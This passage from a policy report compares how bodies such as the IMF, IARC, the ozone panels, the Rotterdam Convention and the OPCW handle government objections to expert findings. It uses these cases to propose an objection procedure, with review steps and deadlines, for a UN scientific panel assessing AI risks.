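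Presumed consent could do harm if a review body adopted it. The IMF used it to loosen a veto that its members already had. The UN Panel needs no state's agreement to publish, so a rule that silence meant consent would imply that an objection meant refusal, giving states a veto they lack today. A review body should instead treat silence as meaning only that the comment period has ended.

No single member can block publication of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, which covers the whole world, although the Executive Board has to approve it. If a document combines separate pages on individual countries, the IMF can drop the page on a country that objects and publish the rest. If a document analyses a group of countries together, every one of them must agree before the IMF can publish it. An AI body that copied this last rule would let either the United States or China stop any joint analysis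 of their AI industries.

Several features of these procedures do not depend on territory or on an existing right of consent. A body could count every delay from the date it first circulated a draft, as in Antarctica, so that repeated requests would not restart the delay period. It could require authors to address comments in the final text but not to accept them. It could hear an objecting state without postponing its decision, as the WHO does. The IMF's practice of announcing a refusal would suit cases where a state withholds evidence, because readers would at least know that it had been requested.

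The WHO's distinction between sources is perhaps the most useful for AI. If a government gave an assessment body confidential details of a cyberattack, it could reasonably expect some control over their release, subject to exceptions agreed in advance. It should not gain the same control over a company's public account of the attack. Governments would have little reason to share confidential details without some protection, but the protection should not cover facts that the body can learn elsewhere. Otherwise, a government could keep information out of a study by handing over a document that contains it.

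The length of the deadlines does not transfer so easily. Suppose the UN Panel had given states notice of its brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September 2026, the day it actually published it:

| Time limit | Earliest publication if a state used all of it |
|---|---|
| 48 hours, as for a disputed health emergency | 23 September 2026 |
| 28 days, as for an IMF report | 19 October 2026 |
| 6 months, as for marine research | 21 March 2027 |
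| 15 months, as in Antarctica | 21 December 2027 |

A well-staffed government could have corrected a figure within forty-eight hours, but one with three AI specialists probably could not. Twenty-eight days would have given the smaller government a fair chance, but companies running similar agents would have gone nearly a month without the Panel's findings. Under the two longest periods, the Panel's warning about current systems would have been out of date by the time it was published.

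## How do bodies that need no government approval handle objections?

When experts can publish without government approval, a state that objects tries instead to block or influence the meeting where governments decide how to respond, the body's budget, or the scientists themselves. The experts usually keep their finding, but governments may not act on it for years. Neither AI body needs government approval to publish, because the UN Panel's members and the Safety Report's Chair control their own texts. At the IPCC, governments approve the summaries.

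### Ozone: governments ask, experts answer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 6, the governments that have joined (the parties) must review their controls at least every four years, using the conclusions of expert panels that they convene. Three panels now cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and technology and economics. The parties decide which questions the panels address, but the panels' reports do not need government approval.

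A government can therefore influence what the experts are asked and what the parties decide, but not what the experts write. For example, the Montreal Protocol has allowed exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, where farmers have no adequate substitute. A government nominates a use and an amount, specialists working under the protocol's technology panel assess the request, and the parties decide. A government that thinks the experts' figure is too low can argue for more at the meeting, but that figure stays on record, so anyone can see how far the parties departed from it.

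The ozone panels also have evidence that no single state controls. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the parties had agreed to stop producing by 2010, had been rising for several years. A year later, researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China, a finding that China could not have prevented by withholding records. The parties asked the panels for more information, China tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

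### IARC and glyphosate

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the WHO's cancer agency, convenes a working group of scientists for each evaluation. The group judges how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer. It assesses hazard (whether something can do harm at all) rather than risk, which also depends on how much people are exposed to it.

Scientists on IARC's working groups serve as individuals and do not represent their governments, according to the agency's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018). Anyone may send written material to the agency, but it asks outsiders not to lobby the scientists, who must report any such contact. IARC warns that it "will publicly reveal any attempt to influence the meeting".

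Under IARC's guidelines, companies can still send observers with scientific credentials to its meetings. The chair may let them speak, generally after a discussion, but they cannot chair a session, draft any part of the text or vote on the classification.

In March 2015 a working group of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. According to FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends its stance on glyphosate as the war of words continues* (2016), EFSA's head called IARC's classification a form of screening and only one part of a risk assessment. IARC relied on public studies, while EFSA also considered unpublished studies from manufacturers.

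An objector could fairly cite EFSA's conclusion, but much of the campaign against IARC targeted the agency and its scientists. Le Monde reported that Monsanto's lawyers sent the same letter to every non-American member of the working group. In October 2017 a Reuters article alleged that IARC had edited "non-carcinogenic" findings out of its review. Republican leaders of the US House science committee questioned the role of Christopher Portier, a scientist who had advised the working group, and whether US taxpayers should keep funding the programme. The committee held a hearing in February 2018. *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests* (2018), a commentary in an occupational health journal, describes a campaign by "those with economic interests" that drew in members of Congress.

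IARC kept the classification and answered its critics in public. In a letter to three committee members, IARC (2018) said that its director knew of no factual basis for the claim of undue influence by Portier. The agency posted its full replies to journalists online and told all parties not to pressure or intimidate its scientists. It also had to reassure the governments that fund it, so in January 2018 its director wrote a briefing note for members of its governing bodies to use when similar accusations came up. The director also agreed with the head of the WHO on steps to take before both organisations' member states met that May.

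The best evidence that the meeting was fair came from Monsanto's own observer. As IARC (2017) pointed out, observers can read all the drafts, and this one told the press that the meeting had followed the agency's procedures. Le Monde reports that the same observer offered to help Monsanto formulate statements against the classification, but did not want the company's public relations staff to name him. His comment that the meeting followed procedure is more credible because it did not help the company.

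IARC has a weaker defense against the charge that it edited out findings because, unlike the IPCC, it does not publish its drafts. Outsiders could not easily check who had changed the text or why, so they had to choose between the agency's account and the journalist's.

The agency then revised its general rules. An advisory group of 21 experts from 10 countries met in November 2018 and considered written comments from the public (IARC, 2019). IARC presents the revision as a scientific update, so it is hard to say how much the glyphosate dispute contributed. The American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, complained that IARC still had no external peer review of its working groups' analysis. The association's members have an obvious interest in milder classifications, but the criticism is reasonable because IARC expects peer review of most of the studies it uses.

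I think the campaign concentrated on IARC partly because a classification can have consequences without a further vote by governments. In 2017 California added glyphosate to its list of chemicals known to cause cancer, under a state law that relies on IARC's findings and can require warning labels. Objectors could not block the classification at a later international meeting, so they had more reason to attack the agency and the scientists.

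### Chrysotile asbestos: ten meetings without a listing

The Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, does have such a meeting. It took effect in 2004 and has 167 parties. When a chemical is listed in its Annex III, which does not ban it, each importing country states whether it will accept shipments. Exporting countries are told of each decision and must respect it.

A chemical usually reaches the list in three steps:

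1. At least two countries from different regions tell the convention's secretariat that they have banned or severely restricted it.
2. The Chemical Review Committee, a group of experts appointed by the parties, checks these notifications against the treaty's criteria. If two of them pass, it can recommend listing and draft guidance for importing countries.
3. The conference of the parties decides by consensus, as Rotterdam Convention (2023) explains.

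The Chemical Review Committee does not examine peer-reviewed research or review a chemical's properties itself, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee* (2025). Its finding on chrysotile, or white asbestos, was therefore that national bans met the Rotterdam Convention's criteria. The medical finding comes from the WHO, which holds that chrysotile causes lung cancer, mesothelioma and other diseases, and wants a worldwide ban, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*.

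The committee recommended listing chrysotile in February 2005 and adopted the draft guidance a year later. In 2006 the parties agreed that chrysotile met the criteria but could not agree to list it. They have failed to agree at every regular meeting since, ten in all.

The convention's own records are a poor guide to who objected. For example, the draft report of the 2025 meeting (Rotterdam Convention, 2025) attributes most statements on other chemicals to "one representative" or "several representatives". The names in the table come from other accounts:

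- 2006: India Together
- 2008: IndustriALL's *Canada Again Serves as Roadblock at Rotterdam Convention on Asbestos*, by a trade union federation
- 2011: Insurance Journal (2011), quoting a UN spokesman
- 2013: The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos*
- 2015: Larson (2015), in *Russia helps block export restriction on asbestos*
- 2017: Chemistry World
- 2023: Kazan-Allen, in *UN Convention Defiled*, for an anti-asbestos campaign
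- 2025: Allan, Dubrova and colleagues (2025), in *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*

| Meeting | States named as objecting |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | Canada, India |
| October 2008 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Philippines, Ukraine, Vietnam, with Canada working behind the scenes |
| June 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| May 2013 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam, Zimbabwe |
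| May 2015 | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
| May 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| May 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
| May 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia |

The parties also failed to agree in 2019 and 2022. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are on every list of objectors from 2008 on. Canada, which led the opposition in 2006, does not appear after 2011, but a single objector is enough to block a listing.

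On 7 May 2025 Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile was harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Laos, Belarus, India and Kyrgyzstan cited chrysotile's importance to their economies, and Zimbabwe asked to wait for new evidence. The six objectors made up less than 4% of the parties. The conference put chrysotile on the agenda of its next meeting, due in Panama City in 2027.

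### The veto covers the decision, not the finding

The states that objected to listing chrysotile asbestos did not have to refute the committee, but they could not withdraw its recommendation either. *Chrysotile asbestos*, a page on the Rotterdam Convention's website, still includes the recommendation, the draft guidance and information from governments that have restricted the mineral. An importing country can use this information to impose its own ban. The objectors have blocked only the formal procedure that would make exporting countries respect an importing country's refusal.

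Separating the finding from the decision also lets readers see why a government objects. When a state cites its economy, readers can tell that it is giving a reason not to act on the finding rather than disputing it. If that state could veto the committee's text, it could keep the finding from being published.

But public access to the finding does not fully make up for the blocked decision. Allan and colleagues report that Solidar Suisse, a Swiss labour organisation, and some trade unions suggested that the asbestos lobby uses the failure to list chrysotile as proof that workers can use it safely. Importing countries with few specialists lose the most, because the treaty was meant to send them this information so that they would not have to look for it.

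Persistence sometimes overcomes objections. The parties agreed in 2015 that certain formulations of the pesticide fenthion met the criteria for listing, and listed them in 2025. Observers wondered whether technical help with alternatives had changed the objectors' minds. But the conference listed only two of the ten chemicals it considered that year, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

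In 2023, supporters of listing tried to get around the consensus rule by proposing a new annex that would bind only the countries that ratified it. Those countries could then add blocked chemicals to it by vote. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes but received 92 of 132, or 70%, which left it seven short (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). Only six states objected to chrysotile that year, so many of the 40 governments that voted against the annex must have had another reason, such as protecting a different chemical or the consensus rule. The ballot was secret, so nobody can check this explanation against individual votes.

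Objectors have also tried to turn repeated refusal into a permanent veto. In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed letting the conference drop any item left unresolved after three regular meetings. Chrysotile had already been on the agenda at nine. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after other parties discussed it.

### The chemical weapons board

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Scientific Advisory Board, made up of independent experts, reports to the Director-General, and states do not approve its reports. Under Article VIII of the convention, the Director-General sets up the Board in order to give member states specialised advice. The Director-General appoints the Board's members after consulting states and passes on their advice, usually with a response.

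In 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The Director-General asked the Board for advice on new types of nerve agent, and it replied within months. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, but the Board only had to answer a technical question. In November 2019 member states, including Russia, agreed by consensus to add such agents to the treaty's control lists. Governments made the proposals, so the Board's advice was at most one cause of the change.

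This arrangement protects the scientists, because a state that dislikes a report has to take it up with the Director-General. But much then depends on one person, who could play down the advice or avoid asking an awkward question. States can also remove that person. In 2002 they voted to dismiss the first Director-General, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States. The dispute did not concern the Board, but any successor would know that a powerful government had forced Bustani out.

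### Speed, retreat and cost

| | Ozone panels | IARC | Rotterdam committee | OPCW board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The parties | IARC, with expert advice | Governments, by notifying bans | Mainly the Director-General |
| Speed | Full assessments every four years or so, other reports on request | Glyphosate: an eight-day meeting, with the result public ten days later | Chrysotile: a year from recommendation to draft guidance | Nerve agents: months |
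| Where objections go | The parties' decisions | Press, legislators, funders | Conference of the parties | The Director-General |
| Main cost | Parties may grant exemptions against advice | Funding threats and pressure on scientists | Recommendations without action | Dependence on one official |

All four can work faster than bodies whose texts governments approve, and the delays at Rotterdam come almost entirely after the experts have finished.

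None of the disputes described here ended with experts withdrawing or weakening a finding because a state objected. IARC does revise its classifications when the evidence changes. In 1991 it classified coffee as possibly causing bladder cancer, and in 2016 it decided the evidence no longer supported this. But a few well-known disputes can't show how often experts give in to objections, because a finding they softened before publication would probably never have caused a dispute.

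Pressure can also reach the experts indirectly. In 2025 two parties blocked Central and Eastern Europe's nominations to the expert bodies of the Rotterdam Convention and its sister treaties. As a result, the review committee has had no members from that region since 30 April 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 September 2025* (2025). The committee's chair told the 2025 conference that funding cuts had reduced training and that the committee now had too few meeting days to clear its backlog. There is no sign that the cuts were meant to punish the committee, but a body short of time produces fewer findings for states to object to.

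### How far the comparison with AI holds

The UN Panel resembles the Rotterdam committee in that a government can refuse to endorse its conclusions at the Global Dialogue without changing the science itself. That should reduce some of the pressure on the Panel's members, as long as their findings have no automatic consequences. If a country passed a law restricting any AI system that the Panel called dangerous, the Panel would be in IARC's position, and companies and their home governments would have more reason to put pressure on its 40 experts.

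The comparison is weaker on evidence because a few companies hold much of the evidence about the most advanced AI systems, whereas scientists can measure CFC-11 from a neighbouring country and study asbestos in the hospital records of dozens of countries. If the Panel used only public evidence, as IARC does, a company could keep an internal test out of a study by not publishing it. If the Panel accepted confidential evidence, as EFSA did, it would see more, but outsiders could not check its reasoning, and a company that disliked one finding could refuse to help with the next study.

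The Rotterdam committee also depends on others for evidence, in its case governments. In September 2025 it set aside three proposals from Laos about pesticides that had reportedly given farmers headaches and skin irritation. The reports did not establish which products the farmers had used or how much, and Laos had no more information to send. Although the committee was free to reach its own conclusion, it could not supply the missing information itself.

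AI experts may also be harder to separate from the industry. Many cancer researchers have no ties to pesticide makers, but much of the expertise on leading AI models is inside the companies that build them. Velasco and colleagues note that earlier panels have not fully confronted the conflicts of interest this creates, because they dealt mainly with academic or public-sector science. The ozone technology panel is a partial precedent because it has long included industry specialists, but some of their companies stood to gain from selling substitutes for the banned chemicals. By contrast, a finding that every leading AI model shares a danger would give rival developers a common reason to dispute it.

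Blocking a decision also does more harm in a fast-moving field. The 2005 recommendation on chrysotile is as useful to an importing country now as it was then, because the mineral has not changed. The Rotterdam parties normally meet every two years, so a single deferral lasts that long. A finding about AI would still be public after two years, but it would probably describe systems that few people were using.

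## Do objection rights keep powerful states taking part?

The United States left the IPCC in January 2026, although the consensus rule gave it a say over every line of every summary. A month later, China and Russia voted to appoint the members of the UN Panel, whose reports they have no right to approve. Both cases count against the strongest argument for objection rights, which is that powerful states will leave or ignore a scientific body unless they can control what it publishes. They don't refute the argument, because there are very few cases and domestic politics affects them.

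The argument matters more in AI than in most fields because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models. If the American or Chinese government withdrew, an assessment body could lose money and experts, and companies might become less willing to share evidence. That government would also find it easier to dismiss the findings. On this view, a body should accept a somewhat weaker text if that keeps both governments involved.

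### Why control might buy participation

States should be more willing to hand a task to an international body, which political scientists call delegation, if they keep some control. The IPCC's history supports this. Before the IPCC, three international organisations relied on a climate advisory group they had set up in 1986. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter on how the IPCC began, reports that one observer compared the group's six members to private consultants. The US Department of Energy had rejected the conclusions of a 1985 scientific conference because government officials had not prepared them. American agencies disagreed about climate policy, and as a compromise they recommended an intergovernmental body.

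The US likely helped create the IPCC partly to control any discussion of cutting emissions. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC*, the Reagan administration feared strong pronouncements from independent scientists more than it feared a prestigious new climate body. Pielke (2026), in *Leaving the IPCC and UNFCCC is Bad for the United States*, also thinks the US helped create the IPCC to push back against climate activism, and argues that the panel still serves American interests.

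A second theory builds on the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 distinction between two things unhappy members of an organisation can do, which are to complain (voice) or to leave (exit). If the two are substitutes, a state that can block decisions has less need to leave. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, presents a simple model of this. A weaker member gains θ from joining. A dominant group can then pass a policy that reduces that gain by *x*, to θ − *x*. If decisions need unanimity, the weaker member blocks the policy. If they don't, but members can leave freely, the dominant group has to keep *x* below θ or lose the member.

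Founders of international organisations seem to have expected that states without a veto would want a way out. Among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, Daßler and colleagues found that clauses allowing members to leave were more common where decisions did not need unanimity. This is evidence of what governments worried about when they signed, but it doesn't show that states with a veto stay longer.

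The model also fits scientific bodies less well than trade or military ones. A state that leaves a trade organisation no longer has to follow its rules, but a state that leaves the IPCC will still appear in its graphs. It gains from leaving only if

c + e > b

where *c* is the cost of membership, *e* is the part of the harm from unwelcome findings that the state escapes by leaving, and *b* is the benefit of membership. An approval right raises *b*, because a member can soften the text. But if the body will publish anyway, *e* is usually small, so most states have little reason to leave even without an approval right. The exception is a state powerful enough that its departure would lead others to discount the findings. The argument for approval rights is therefore strongest for the United States and China.

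### How the United States left

On 7 January 2026, after a review he had ordered in February 2025, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum directing US agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), gives a single reason for all 66, that membership is "contrary to the interests of the United States".

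The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) adds that many of these bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs" and waste taxpayers' money. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the institutions redundant, badly run, captured by hostile interests or a threat to American sovereignty, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). None of the three statements contains a complaint about how the IPCC approves its reports or about the United States having too little say in them.

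The IPCC has no procedure for leaving, since any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. A state withdraws by staying away, and Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) shows that the US government had already been doing this for a year. It did not let its officials attend the Hangzhou session in early 2025, the first session the country had missed since the IPCC's founding in 1988. It also missed the Lima session, nominated no authors for the new assessment and paid nothing in 2025. The right to help decide the outlines of the next reports at Hangzhou was not enough to make the government send a delegation.

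The January list reflects the bodies' subjects more than their procedures. It includes the IPCC and IPBES, where the United States could help approve the summaries, but not the Montreal Protocol or the OPCW, whose expert reports need no such approval. Carbon Brief counts 18 bodies on the list that deal with climate change, biodiversity or clean energy. An administration that objects to climate policy would probably have left the IPCC whatever its rules were.

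Other American choices fit better with the argument that objection rights keep powerful states taking part. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, point out that the United States is staying in the UN, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest vote. It is mostly leaving smaller bodies where it has less influence. But a veto over UN military action matters far more to a state than a veto over a sentence about emissions, so it might keep a state in when the other would not.

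The US also left the World Health Organization, where it had a vote but no veto over warnings about outbreaks. HHS's *Termination of U.S. Membership in the World Health Organization* (2026) announced the end of US membership on 22 January, within a month of the country's withdrawal from a body whose text it could block.

### The same right under different presidents

American participation in the IPCC has changed with the party in power, while the panel's approval rules have stayed much the same. The first Trump administration cut funding in 2017, a later administration restored it, and the second Trump administration stopped it again. Every president had the same approval right, so the right cannot explain why some used it and others did not. The US has similarly left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's education and science organisation. It left under Ronald Reagan, returned in 2003 under George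 W. Bush, left in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

The right to approve the text may still have helped keep less hostile governments involved. The first Trump administration cut US funding for the IPCC but continued to send delegates to its sessions. The approval right is one plausible explanation, since a government that distrusts a report has more reason to attend if it can change the wording.

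Evidence from other organisations suggests that states leave mostly for political reasons. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. Countries were more likely to leave when their policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when their power was declining. They found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it. Their count covers only treaty-based organisations, so it would not include the IPCC or the UN Panel. Authority is also not the same as the lack of a veto, so the finding does not directly test whether objection rights keep states taking part.

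### Why China and Russia accepted a panel they can't control

China and Russia may have had enough control over the UN Panel without a right of approval. Its mandate excludes military AI, and both governments can refuse to endorse its findings at the Global Dialogue. If that explains their votes, states want some control before they delegate, but they can accept control over the mandate and the political response instead of control over the text.

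Voting for the Panel required little of either country, though. Neither is among the donors named in the Panel's Preliminary Report, and supporting the Panel against American opposition may have been attractive in itself. Their support will face a harder test if the Panel publishes a finding that damages a Chinese company or asks for evidence that Beijing would rather not share.

The COVID-19 investigation suggests how China might respond. China cooperated while its scientists had an equal say over the conclusions, and refused once the WHO proposed laboratory audits. This is the best evidence that giving states control secures their cooperation, but the resulting study could barely test the laboratory hypothesis. An AI body might have to consider a similar trade-off if it wanted to enter a data centre, though not if it reviewed published research.

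### Do governments make more use of findings they approved?

Bodies with approval rights don't have clearly higher participation.

| Body | Do governments approve the text? | Governments involved | What they have done with the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Yes, the summaries | 195 members, with the United States now absent | Drew on them for the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C limit |
| Ozone panels | No | 198 parties to the parent treaty | Used them to tighten controls, with some exemptions |
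| Rotterdam committee | No | 167 parties | Listed some chemicals, but blocked chrysotile at ten meetings |
| UN Panel | No | Appointed by a General Assembly of 193 | Too early to tell |

The count for the ozone treaty comes from the United Nations text of a 2025 opinion by the International Court of Justice. The comparison is rough because governments join treaties for many reasons besides the science. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. But its near-universal membership shows that governments will work for decades with experts whose reports they cannot edit.

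Approval has not secured the IPCC's funding either. The United States has supplied about 30% of voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, roughly $67 million, more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union. When the US cut its payments in 2017, other countries gave more. The current shortfall looks harder to fill. Berwyn (2026), in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, reports that the IPCC warned of an "accelerating decline" in contributions in October 2025, and that its scientists wrote an open letter about a funding crunch a year later. Other bodies have different budgets and tasks, so the IPCC's difficulties can't show whether approval attracts or repels donors.

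Research on why governments trust international advice doesn't directly test the effect of state approval. Liese, Herold and colleagues surveyed policy officials in the national ministries of 121 countries about the expertise of international organisations' staff. Officials gave the most recognition to organisations they thought dealt effectively with global problems. Perceived objectivity mattered least of the factors studied, and perceived impartiality did not explain an organisation's standing.

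If officials care mainly about effectiveness, as these results suggest, a government's signature and the independence of the authors may both add little to a report's authority. However, the survey was about permanent staff rather than panels of outside scientists, and it measured perceptions rather than what ministries did with the advice.

Scholars and diplomats have disagreed about this since the IPCC began. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations that led to the 1992 climate convention, believed that the IPCC's intergovernmental design had educated many officials and made them more willing to negotiate. He had seen this effect at first hand, but he had no similar climate panel without government members to compare the IPCC with. The political scientist Peter Haas and a colleague have argued that science has more potential influence the more independent it is from policy, and Hughes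 notes that Haas has criticised the IPCC's intergovernmental nature for this reason.

### What defenders of approval can reply

Defenders of objection rights can point to the influence of IPCC reports. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted that most participants in a climate case recognised the reports as "authoritative assessments". Reuters (2026) says the reports influence governments because hundreds of international experts write them and every member state approves them. Approval could matter in court as it does in negotiations, because a government would struggle to dispute a sentence that its own delegates had accepted.

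This is a good argument for approval, but the two causes that Reuters names are hard to separate. Carbon Brief's *What the world court's landmark opinion means for climate change* reports that the International Court of Justice met privately with the IPCC's chair and eight other climate scientists before issuing its climate opinion. To understand the findings, the judges asked the authors rather than the delegates who had approved them. Approval may have reassured the judges beforehand. But decisions with legal force also rest on findings that no government approved, as when California listed glyphosate because of IARC's classification.

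Defenders can also argue that the United States is a poor test, because a state that leaves may have cared little about the text. India, Saudi Arabia and Russia have been unhappy with the IPCC for years and have stayed. India's representative, Thiagarajan Jayaraman, told Reuters that the IPCC's reports in some instances "simply ducked" questions of equity. Russia's economy ministry warned that aligning the reports with UN negotiations could compromise the IPCC's independence. Without a vote on the summaries or the timetable, these governments might have stopped attending and told their negotiators to reject the science.

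Objection rights may keep some powerful states taking part, and evidence on states that left can't rule that out. But these governments have little to lose by staying, and membership lets them influence the timetable and budget. Some of what they want doesn't require approval rights. Just over half of the lead authors and editors of the IPCC's next assessment come from developing countries or economies in transition. This partly answers a concern raised in the 1980s by Bert Bolin, who became the IPCC's first chair, that many countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part.

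### What a concession would buy

When a state threatens to leave, the body has to guess whether the threat is serious. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite an estimate that governments do not carry out about 90% of such threats. Some of these threats are serious, but the states stay after they get what they wanted. In 2018, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and stayed. But if a body offered an approval right after every threat, it would often reward states that would have stayed anyway, and other states would learn to threaten.

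One state's departure can lead others to leave. Eight countries left the UN Industrial Development Organization within five years of Britain's exit in 2012, although they may just have shared Britain's complaints. States much more often leave alone, and the remaining members sometimes find it easier to agree. That has not happened at the IPCC, where governments working without the United States failed to settle the timetable throughout 2026.

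About half of the states that withdraw from an organisation later return, often after a change of government. An approval right would last much longer than the government that demanded it, because removing it would require the agreement of states that had come to rely on it. The UN would also find it very hard to give such a right to the United States and China alone. If all 193 member states had it and the Panel needed consensus, any one of them could hold up a finding about American or Chinese AI, even one that both governments would accept.

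## What objection procedure would suit an AI risk assessment body?

A suitable procedure would give every state advance notice and a quick independent check of its objection. An objection could cause at most a short delay, and the experts would stay in charge of the text. Neither of the main AI bodies has such a procedure, and the published proposals for the UN Panel cover only parts of one.

### What others have proposed

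The most detailed plan for involving governments predates the Panel. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) responded to the first draft of the resolution, which proposed a 40-member advisory committee, elected by the General Assembly but serving in a personal capacity, and a separate committee of 20 experts. Morse and colleagues wanted to give the 40 seats to member states instead. Their council would meet three times a year and approve both the choice of experts and the annual report.

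The experts would write the annual report, and changing their wording would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 of 40 members. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent. The council would try to approve the whole report by consensus but could fall back on a two-thirds vote. Morse and colleagues chose this rule because a yearly report leaves no time for the IPCC's consensus procedure. A working group would release short reports on urgent subjects as preliminary drafts as soon as it had approved them, without sending them to the council.

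The two-thirds rule stops a single state from blocking the annual report, but 14 states could still withhold approval, and the proposal doesn't say what would happen to the report then. The proposal also lets governments overrule the experts on a finding, without the IPCC's requirement that a summary match the chapters behind it. The developing countries' bloc has 134 of the UN's 193 members. With the same share of the council, it would have about 28 seats, one more than it would need to rewrite any sentence. The real number could differ, because Morse and colleagues would reserve three or four seats for each region and fill the rest by election. The bloc also might not vote together, since developing countries have split before, over the IPCC's timetable.

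The plan works least well for dangerous details. If a state used a dissent footnote to object that a paragraph describes an unfixed flaw, the paragraph would stay in place and the footnote would show attackers where to look.

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden worry more about influence from governments and donors. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2025), in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference*, proposed a scientific advisory board to oversee and peer-review the Panel's work, an ethics committee to supervise nominations, and fixed annual funding from the UN. After the Panel's first report, Tucker and colleagues addressed three requests to the Panel itself:

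- publish how it assesses evidence, chooses priorities and decides when members disagree
- publish meeting summaries, the evidence it receives and its answers to expert feedback
- print competing scientific views side by side, with a stated level of confidence in each

They addressed two more proposals to the member states and the UN Secretariat. One was to create a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must step aside. The other was to pool donors' money and separate the Panel from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy mandate. These measures would make objections easier to judge, because a state could point to a published method that the authors had not followed. The measures don't specify what the Panel should do after it receives an objection.

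States have asked for less than either group of researchers. According to UN Transcripts, at the General Assembly's June 2026 briefing Pakistan asked for early clarity on the preliminary report's scope, South Korea for an early copy, and Britain for published methods. The European Union suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including malicious use of AI by non-state actors. No delegation asked for a right to approve, delay or stop a report. Governments that want such a right may be waiting for the 2027 review to ask for it, so the lack of a request in June is weak evidence that none wants one.

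### A model procedure

The procedure below is this report's own combination of rules from the bodies described in earlier sections, and no body uses it as a whole. Its time limits are judgements and could reasonably be a little longer or shorter.

1. Any UN member state may object to a study, once, through a single named office. Companies and researchers may report errors and unfixed flaws, which the authors must check, but only a state can ask for a review. The International AI Safety Report's 2024 rules left out most small countries.
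2. A state may object on five grounds: classified information, trade secrets, details that help attackers, factual error, and a subject outside the mandate. It must name the passage and the smallest change that would satisfy it. The European Court of Justice required listed reasons even when Germany wanted to withhold its own letters.
3. Damage to reputation or markets is not a ground, but a state that a study names may have a reply of up to 500 words printed with it. The IMF treats political embarrassment in the same way.
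4. The Panel gives notice twice. It announces a study's subject when work begins, and states then have 14 days to object that the subject is outside the mandate. Later it sends every state the draft findings. The technical detail goes only to the states where the companies concerned are based, because a full draft in the hands of 193 governments would probably leak, as an IPCC draft did.
5. Silence means only that the comment period has ended, because the Panel, unlike the IMF, needs no state's consent to publish.
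6. Three independent reviewers check each objection. The Panel draws them by lot from a list of 15 people published in advance, leaving out anyone from the objecting state or the company concerned. METR's work on Anthropic's risk report showed that outsiders can judge a redaction without revealing what it hides.
7. The reviewers advise, and the Panel decides by majority. If it rejects their advice, it publishes its reasons, much as a state building in Antarctica must address comments but need not accept them.
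8. The Panel chooses the mildest remedy that prevents the harm, starting with a correction and moving through a rough figure and a redaction to a delay. Every redaction carries a date on which the Panel will reconsider it, as Navaie recommends for researchers who withhold their own results.
9. All the objections to a study, taken together, can delay it by no more than 14 days from its planned publication date. A shared limit prevents repeated deferrals like those at the IPCC. When the 14 days are up, the Panel publishes the study but may keep a dangerous detail out of it for longer.
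10. A public log gives each objection, its ground, the reviewers' advice, the decision and any reply. The log opens on the planned publication date even if the study is late, so readers can see who delayed it without relying on reporters in the room, as they largely do at the IPCC.

Urgent briefs need shorter deadlines. In the table, day 0 is the day the draft goes out.

| Step | Standard track | Fast track |
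|---|---|---|
| Who receives the draft | All states | Only the states concerned |
| Last day to object | Day 14 | Day 2 |
| Reviewers' advice | Day 21 | Day 4 |
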